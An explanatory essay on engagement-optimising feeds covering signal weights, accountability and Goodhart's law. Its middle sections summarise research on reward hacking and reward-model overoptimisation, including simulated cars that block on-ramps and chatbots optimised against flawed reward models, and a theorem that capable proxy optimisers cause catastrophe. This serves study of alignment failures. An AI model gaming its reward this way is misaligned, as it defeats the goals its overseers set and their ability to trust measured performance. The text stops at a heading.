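# Can an AI system that optimises engagement or outcomes be held to account? Proxy goals, opacity and responsibility

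## What does it mean to hold an engagement-optimising system to account?

A ranking system, or recommender system, is software that scores the items a service could show and selects which ones each user sees. Ranking systems order the posts on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) and pick the next video on YouTube and TikTok. Nearly all of them optimise for engagement, meaning user behaviour the company can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time.

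Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal people care about. That goal is harder to define. A user may want to keep up with friends, or to learn what happened today without feeling worse for it, while the company wants revenue and the public has an interest in what millions of people come to believe. These aims conflict, and usually nobody measures them directly. Systems outside social media also optimise proxies. A hospital that wants to know which patients are most ill may use a system that ranks them by what their treatment will cost. Developers train chatbots partly on whether users approve of the answers, which is different from whether the answers are right.

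When optimising the proxy does not serve the true goal, people want somebody to answer for the result, and they often demand that "the algorithm" be held to account. Whether that demand makes sense depends on what the software does, which parts of it people chose, and what accountability requires. Social media feeds are the easiest place to start because so much about them is public.

### How a feed gets its order

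The earliest recommenders relied on people's ratings. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate each post with a single keystroke. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, so designers turned to things users did anyway, like clicking a headline or buying a product. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a more basic reason for the reliance on engagement. A company may care about advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps even civic life, but its software can't use these goals to choose which of several hundred posts to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because every post shown produces an immediate signal.

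The system starts by gathering candidate posts. On X, these come from accounts the user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted keywords. Facebook runs a lightweight model that cuts the pool to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

For each remaining post, a trained model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions. The list that X (2026) published in May has fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering over a post, as well as four negative ones: "not interested", mute, block and report. The estimates are based on past behaviour, roughly on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

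Next the system multiplies each probability by a signal weight, a number that people at the company set to fix how much that action counts, and adds up the products:

score = Σ (signal weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Unwelcome actions have negative weights, so a post ranks lower if the user will probably report it. The system then makes some corrections, for instance to keep one prolific author from filling the screen.

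Suppose a user has two posts waiting. Post A is a friend's photo of a repaired bicycle, and Post B is a stranger's claim that cyclists should lose the vote. The user is fairly likely to like A but unlikely to comment on it, whereas people tend to argue with posts like B. Each like has a weight of 1.

| | Post A (bicycle) | Post B (cyclists' votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
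| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Score if a reply has weight 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Score if a reply has weight 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

With a reply weight of 2, A's score is 0.20 + (2 × 0.01) = 0.22 and B's is 0.05 + (2 × 0.05) = 0.15, so the bicycle comes first. With a reply weight of 10, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.55, so B comes first. The order flips at a weight of 3.75. Somebody changed only the reply weight; the posts, the user and the model's predictions stayed the same. An operator who disliked the outcome could change another weight. If the user has a 2 per cent chance of pressing "not interested" on B and a 0.2 per cent chance on A, a weight of −20 for that action lowers A's score to 0.26 and B's to 0.15, which puts the bicycle first again.

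Real operators make edits of this kind. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula called "meaningful social interactions", in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. By 2020 the company had cut that to 1.5 times, according to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents. X changed its reply weight in the summer of 2026. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds and that the company had responded by giving the predictor a 15x boost for friends' posts, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code that X released that August, suggests a smaller boost. In that code, friends' posts get 15 points on top of the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times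 as large. Bier said that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer was unconvinced, based on one feed.

The same release gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take that action, and the score does not add up other people's likes and reports. A claim that circulated, that one report cancels 468 likes, therefore misreads the weights. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

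### The professed goal, the proxy and the learned behaviour

People who argue about feeds tend to confuse the goal an operator claims to have, the proxy in its formula, and the behaviour the trained model has learned from data.

Stated goals are agreeable and vague. Meta tells users that its system ranks posts higher when it predicts they will "provide more value for you". Facebook (2021), writing for engineers, presented ranking as the way to stop promotions and talkative acquaintances from burying posts by the people a user is closest to. These goals may be sincere, but "value" is not an action that a model can observe or predict, and it does not appear in any row of the table above.

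A proxy is the measure an operator optimises in place of value to users. Early news recommenders used clicks on headlines, and Partnership on AI writes that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". That difference tends to grow once a system optimises for clicks, an effect known as Goodhart's law. An operator choosing a proxy decides which user actions to predict and how to weight them. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not predict whether a user would pause over a post. In a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan counted that in its favour, since people pause over plenty of trash they would never share. X's 2026 list of predicted actions does include pausing. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October 2026 Musk announced a model that better predicts viewing time and a new retrieval model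 designed to find posts people read to the end. Retrieval gathers the posts to be ranked, so here a proxy helps determine which posts are considered before the system applies any signal weights.

The learned behaviour lies in the model parameters, the numbers inside the trained network that turn a user's history and a post into a probability. Engineers do not set these numbers by hand. In 2010 Facebook's engineers still decided by hand that photos should count for more than text. Their later system learned such preferences from data, separately for each user, and X now says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its own system. Operators may not expect the results. Some years ago Black users of Netflix complained that it was showing them film thumbnails with minor Black characters, apparently on the basis of race. Netflix replied that it does not ask users about race.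 Narayanan sees no contradiction, because viewing history correlates with race, and a model that personalises by viewing history can end up sorting people by race without being designed to. Reading the source code would not have revealed this. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, makes the same point about X, where earlier versions of the code openly contained a preference for Musk's posts and any such preference would now be inside the trained model.

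People choose both the professed goal and the proxy, sometimes setting the proxy's weights to three decimal places. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who reads each code release, listed the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. The weight grew in magnitude by exactly 10 per cent each time, which strongly suggests that a person adjusted it. Nobody chooses the model parameters this way, but people do choose the training data, the actions to predict, and whether to release the model after testing it. "The algorithm did it" is therefore partly true of the learned behaviour but false of the signal weights. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" when discussing how much blame remains if nobody intended the learned behaviour.

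Confusing these things leads to bad arguments. For example, a critic complains that the feed is full of angry strangers, which is largely learned behaviour, and the company answers that it wants people to see what they value, which is a professed goal. Neither mentions the reply weight, which is the only one of the three that someone could change the same day.

A further complication is that users and authors react to what the feed shows them. Narayanan thinks many familiar problems of social media arise from the software and its users together, and that researchers are still far from being able to separate their effects.

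### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping and has since become a term of general praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in 2007 that it had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* proposed a narrower meaning that an observer could check against the facts. An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they have to be possible. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only handing over information.

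Several things that pass for accountability do not meet this definition. Transparency is not enough, because publishing documents does not oblige anyone to answer questions about them. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X put its signal weights online in August 2026. A future forum could use those weights to question X, but publishing them did not create such a forum. Consulting users about a new design is not accountability either, since accountability looks back at what the actor has already done. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which matters for software because an engineer can control a model, by retraining it or switching it off, without anyone having to justify what was done.

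Holding the system to account therefore normally means holding its operator to account. Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. A record of a ranking model's output probabilities may be good evidence of what happened, but it is not a justification. Someone has to defend setting the reply weight at 10 rather than 2, and must stand to lose something if the defence is poor. Chatbots complicate this slightly because they can give reasons on request. But a chatbot, like a ranking model, has no money or position to lose, while the company that deploys it has both.

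Responsibility may be hard to trace inside the company. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a policy, and leave so often before the results are in, that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. A feed may well have this problem, since the people who choose which actions to predict need not be the people who train the model or set the weights. A forum can blame the person at the top or try to apportion blame among individuals. Courts and regulators often take the simpler approach of treating the organisation itself as the actor, which lets them judge the outcome without establishing which employee caused it.

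Bovens was writing about public bodies, especially those of the European Union, and one part of his account does not apply to companies. A ministry answers to parliament through a chain of delegation that starts with the voters. A company's ranking team is not part of any such chain, so its duty to explain itself has to come from a statute, a contract, a lawsuit or a voluntary promise by the company.

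The definition yields four tests for any system that optimises a proxy.

1. Is there a standard? A forum cannot judge conduct without a norm to set it against. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because it rests on detailed rules, and for feeds such rules are often missing. An analysis by the News Quality Initiative of one local news feed, for Des Moines, found that four outlets supplied 85 of 100 top-five articles. It called for more variety, Partnership on AI notes, but did not specify how many outlets would be enough. Everyone could see the figure and nobody could say that it broke a rule.

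2. Can anyone see a breach? The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, puts "establishing facts and assigning causality" at the start of the process. A user sees one feed and cannot tell a reply weight of 10 from a reply weight of 2. The company can see more, because it can try a change on randomly chosen users and compare them with a control group. Even that has a blind spot, as Narayanan explains: damage to something everyone shares, such as democratic politics, reaches the control group as well, so the two groups may look alike.

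3. Is there someone to answer? This takes an identifiable person or organisation with a duty to explain itself to a particular forum, and with something to lose.

4. Can anyone change the conduct? Here the test asks for more than Bovens does, since a fine counts as a consequence even if the actor pays it and carries on. For users, a penalty that leaves the ranking alone is not worth much. The difficulty of making a change also varies. An operator can revise a signal weight by editing a file. To alter learned behaviour it usually has to retrain the model, on different data or towards a different target, and then test the result, because there is no single parameter to look up that puts the quarrel about cyclists above the bicycle.

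## Why does optimising a stand-in measure pull away from the real goal?

Clickbait is a small example of a general problem that economists encountered before computer scientists did. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that two quantities rise and fall together, start steering one to control the other, and find that they no longer move together.

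The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about audits of British universities, drawing on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence covers every measure and allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency of statistical patterns.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. His example of this principle, now called Campbell's law, was school tests. Once teachers teach to the test, the scores reveal less about what pupils know, and the teaching also gets worse. Unlike Goodhart's remark, which doesn't require anyone to cheat, Campbell's law is about people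 who know what is being measured and act on it, and it includes the damage to the activity itself.

The popular slogan does not distinguish between two outcomes that matter very differently to users. In the first, the measure stops being informative but nobody is worse off. For example, among the top twenty posts in a feed, the predicted number of replies may not indicate which is best, although all twenty are better than a random post. In the second, the top posts are worse than random ones, so users are worse off than if the system had not optimised at all. Both count as a Goodhart failure, in which a proxy that tracked the true goal stops tracking it because a system is optimising the proxy.

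### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines each in one line, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the first two at more length.

Regressional failure requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The same problem affects a feed that sorts by predicted replies, because the top post got there partly by being worth discussing and partly because the model overestimated it. Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score, but if every score is equally noisy, the discount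 corrects the forecast and leaves the posts in the same order.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary posts, one with twelve replies has probably led to a better conversation than one with two, but a post with twelve thousand replies has quite possibly led to a fight. Someone who had studied only ordinary posts would have no warning of this, so extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

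In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated in the data, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Friends reply to each other because they are friends, so an app that prompts more replies, say by offering half-written ones, raises the count without making anyone a better friend.

Adversarial failure happens when people game the proxy, so it is the closest of these mechanisms to Campbell's law. For example, an author who has read X's published weights knows that replies count for far more than likes, and can end every post with an insult to provoke replies.

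An operator needs to know which mechanism is at work, because the remedies differ. A more accurate reply predictor reduces regressional failure, but it doesn't stop the system from promoting the insults. It may even lead the system to promote them more, because it will better predict that people will reply to them.

### Picking the best of a thousand

A numerical example illustrates the regressional mechanism. Suppose a feed must choose one post out of 1,000. Each post has a true value to the user, which nobody can see, and a score equal to that value plus an error. Values and errors are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average post is worth 0, and about one in 44 is worth more than 2.

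If the system could measure value directly, it would pick the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws, which averages about 3.24. But it can only measure the score. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores therefore averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6.

How much of that 4.6 is value? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for quantities with mean zero reduces to

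expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Here both variances are 1, so on average half the score is value and half is error. The chosen post has an expected true value of about 2.3, half its score. That is well short of the 3.2 that was available, but still far better than a random post.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for high proxy scores, which here means the number of posts it can choose from. The table shows what happens as that number grows. In the last column, the error follows a Cauchy distribution instead of a normal one. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are so thick that it has no mean.

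| Posts to choose from | Winner's score (normal error) | Winner's true value (normal error) | True value if visible | Winner's true value (Cauchy error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | below 0.00001 |

With normal error, choosing among more posts always increases the value to the user, but by less than it increases the score. With Cauchy error, choosing among a thousand posts gives the user almost no value, and less than choosing among ten.

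This happens because the Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed: its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, usually one of them is huge. In the example, only the error is heavy-tailed. The highest score among 1,000 posts is typically in the hundreds, while no post is worth much more than 3, so the winner is the post with the biggest error. On average, that post is worth the same as any other.

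*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the general result. Suppose that error and value are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), and that the tail of value is sufficiently thinner. Then, as the score threshold rises without limit, the expected value of the items that pass it falls back to the average over all items, so the optimisation achieves nothing. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, while value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit instead.

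The options that score highest on a stand-in measure can also be worse than average on the real goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines cases where the measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top scorers in these cases, a higher score on the measure goes with a lower value on the goal.

There is little evidence on whether real systems have such errors. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Kwa and colleagues tested two of these models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The team concluded that the tails were probably thin, but noted that a stronger search might find extreme scores they had missed.

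A feed like X's gives another reason to doubt the worst case, because its score is a weighted sum of probabilities. No probability exceeds 1, so the score has a maximum and its error is bounded. But the error can still behave like a heavy-tailed one below that maximum if the system overestimates a few posts enormously and most only slightly.

### Errors that depend on value

The independence assumption matters at least as much as the tails, which get most of the attention in this literature. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is again standard normal. The score is exactly right for very good and very bad posts, those worth more than 1 or less than −1. For posts in between, it has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of value and has thin tails, so the score looks like a good proxy.

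As the score threshold rises, the expected value of the posts above it falls towards zero. A very good post can score above 6 only if it is worth more than 6, which is true of about one post in a billion. A middling post needs only an error of about three standard deviations in its favour, which happens to roughly one post in a thousand. A system that selects strongly enough for high scores will therefore fill the feed with mediocre posts that its model overrated by chance.

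Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and sorted the results by what happens to the goal. In the "benign" case, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the top scorers, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the "weak" case the goal stays below its maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum.

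If value and error are jointly normal, and value varies more than error does, the outcome is benign even when the two are correlated. For a score above a high threshold m, the expected value is approximately

m × (Var(value) + Cov) / (Var(value) + Var(error) + 2 Cov)

where Cov is the covariance of value and error. With both variances at 1 and no covariance this gives m/2, the same half as before. The numerator is also the covariance between value and score. So in a jointly normal world, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns against it, however hard anyone optimises.

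In their strong case, the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values tend to fall on the items with the least value. Pushing up the score then drives the goal to zero, its minimum. The goal reaches zero faster when the error's tail is thinner, which is the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. Tail thickness alone is therefore not enough to predict how optimising the score will affect the goal.

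For feeds, this is probably the most worrying kind of error. Ragebait is close to a textbook case of low value with a large positive error, since many people reply to it precisely because they dislike it. If X's reply predictor did fuel ragebait, as the company's former head of product wrote, the errors in X's proxy were not independent of value.

### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case using the example of a content feed. The feed's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of these attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being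 very hard, so the designer gives the system a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the feed starts out roughly chronological, with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. As the system raises the proxy, it can pass through a state where all four attributes equal 5 and utility is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is only 10 there, so the system keeps raising it. The proxy reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The proxy and utility are then both 14.1, so utility is lower than the 16 it started at.

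Anyone who tested this system early would have seen the proxy and utility rise together, and would have had good evidence that it worked.

In the example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, which limits the harm. The general theorem removes that comfort. It assumes that:

- people always want more of every attribute;
- resources are limited, so that at some point more of one attribute means less of another;
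- the proxy rises with each attribute it includes, omits at least one, and never changes;
- the system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

The theorem also requires trade-offs such that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, utility ends up below any given level. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to produce such trade-offs. The condition on trade-offs is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that a system may optimise indefinitely while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

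Some of these assumptions are plausible for a feed, since screen space is limited and the formula omits well-being. It is more doubtful that the proxy never changes and that the system optimises it as far as possible. Operators revise their weights every few weeks, and in the same model regular revision can lead to a good outcome.

### When is a proxy safe from gaming?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that could never mislead. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They call a proxy "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher proxy reward and the other has the higher true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is "unhackable", and improving it can never lower the true reward.

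Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on it than another set while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

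The first of those proxies, which looked safe, becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else has an expected proxy reward of 0.6 and an expected true reward of 0.6. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5 has a lower expected proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher expected true reward, 1.5.

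Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy alike. But for a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor treats them all alike.

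The first result uses an extremely strict definition of failure, so it does not prove that all proxies fail, although people sometimes cite it as proof. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders a single pair of policies, even if no learning process would ever move from the one to the other. An optimiser would not settle on the policy of cleaning only the attic 60 per cent of the time, because cleaning both rooms every time scores higher. The same team points out that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and that developers had so far usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

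*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The definition starts from how designers choose proxies. A traffic engineer might pick average vehicle speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. So a reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some "base policy", such as normal driving. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

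In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars that optimised average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing but left the cars on the ramps stuck. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar result in all five of their test environments. Each row below has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | True reward, base policy | True reward after optimising the proxy |
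|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed instead of journey time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of decisions | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot training | A small reward model instead of a large one | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Tomato-watering game | Extra reward for standing where all plants appear watered | 5.9 | 2.4 |

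These figures show that optimising a proxy can be disastrous even when the proxy correlates with the goal. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because the researchers mostly chose environments already known for reward hacking.

More useful is their theorem on how far a system can safely go. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let D measure how differently the new policy behaves, in terms of the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there (technically, the chi-squared divergence). If the gains are in standard deviations, then

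true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 if D is 1. If D is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. The true reward might still have risen, but nobody can infer that from the proxy. A correlation measured on the old behaviour is evidence about similar behaviour, and the on-ramp strategy was so different from normal driving that the old correlation had no bearing on it.

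### Over-optimised reward models

The first careful measurements of how a proxy fails as optimisation pressure rises came from chatbot training. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and tracked the gold score throughout.

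At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy. The formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so optimising twice as far as the best stopping point wipes out the gain. The researchers chose this form using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold scores.

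As the example with 1,000 posts showed, normally distributed error that is independent of quality cannot produce a curve that turns down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy model learns to reward length, and optimisation produces answers far longer than any in that data. Kwa and colleagues, who had found thin tails in similar models, think the errors must depend on quality. The two explanations are compatible, since answers far outside the training data may be both bad and greatly overrated.

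The experiment's gold standard was itself a model, so the curves don't capture any gap between what that model rewards and what people want. The team also thought its language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Models have become far more capable since that work in 2022.

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same over-optimisation with these methods, and the formula that described it for reinforcement learning in 2022 also fitted well here.

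The newest result concerns how much data a proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{K, log M})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Whichever of K and log M is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling on true quality and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

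Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. The peak gold scores fitted this pattern closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy model. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to picking the best of a series of independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is very similar to the example of the 1,000 posts. Their evidence comes from artificial preferences, though, and they have not yet tested the law on human ones.

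### Must every proxy fail?

When a proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing posts by that proxy still yields better posts, however strong the optimisation pressure. The slogan that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target is therefore not literally true. A stronger claim, popular in discussions of AI risk, is that optimising any proxy will lead to disaster if the optimiser is capable enough.

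The theorem closest to this is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). It concerns an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer can convey only a limited amount of information, measured in bits, about what people want. The theorem also requires a world in which pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill ends far worse than doing nothing in particular.

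Marklund and colleagues illustrate that last condition with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls it, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Under these conditions, they prove that optimising almost any such proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Because the danger comes from the agent's competence, they also prove that limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Even here, then, the proxy fails only past a certain level of capability.

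A social media feed is very different from that agent, because it picks from a few hundred candidate posts and its operator can change the objective at any time. The theorem on omitted attributes is a better fit, since the feed's formula leaves out well-being and screen space is scarce. But the theorem describes the end result of optimising a fixed proxy to the limit, not how long a particular feed will take to get there.

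Goodhart's law therefore does not excuse an operator, because the failure it describes is not inevitable. A proxy is likely to stay harmless if its errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to value, if the system stays close to the behaviour on which someone checked the correlation between proxy and value, and if nothing important that the formula omits is being lost. An operator could investigate whether its own system meets these conditions by sampling posts from the very top and the middle of the ranking, finding out what both sets were worth to the people who saw them, and repeating the exercise each time it changes the weights. This requires measuring true value, which is hard even for a sample.

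## Why do clicks and viewing time misstate what people want?

A company that ranks by engagement assumes that people who watch a video to the end wanted to watch it. Economists call this the revealed-preference assumption. It works well for many choices but badly for some that people make without thinking. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

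Like the host, the company in the model means well. It wants its users to be happy and doesn't care about advertising revenue. It goes wrong only because it treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, so replacing a greedy operator with a well-meaning one would not be enough to fix the feed.

### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

The user in this model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self decides whether to open the app at all and knows when it has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's welfare. Three numbers describe the content:

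- Value (v) is what the reflective self gets from each item, on average, while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

Time also has a cost, W, which is what the user would gain from doing something else.

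While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

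If welfare would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and never opens the app.

Suppose that each item is worth 2, that time costs 1 per item, and that a company tries out several changes to its feed.

| Feed | Span | Moreishness | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
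| As moreish as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Making the feed interesting for longer and making it more moreish both lengthen the average session from 5 items to 8, but the first change raises the user's welfare by 3 and the second lowers it by 3. A company that maximises session length will end up at 10 items, where the user is no better off than without the app. If it goes slightly further, its most engaged user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". A company that tracked only session length would have no warning of this.

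Even the full distribution of session lengths may not show how much users benefit, because in this model swapping the span and the moreishness leaves that distribution unchanged. If each item is worth 4, a feed with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5 produces sessions averaging 6 items and a welfare of 14. With a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.8, the distribution is the same but welfare is 2. The formula for session length doesn't include the items' value, so a company could double the value of every item without changing how long its users stay.

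Moreish things are often enjoyable too, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose that value (v) rises with moreishness (p) as v = 2 + p, and that the span is 0.8. As moreishness rises, welfare climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Sessions lengthen throughout, from 5 items to more than 14.

Engagement can also misstate what people want when nobody lacks self-control. A tutorial in ten parts keeps people longer than a short one that answers the question, although each part is worth less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging feed is not the best one for users, it is either more moreish than the best one or has a longer span and a lower value. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

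### Training the feed by ignoring it

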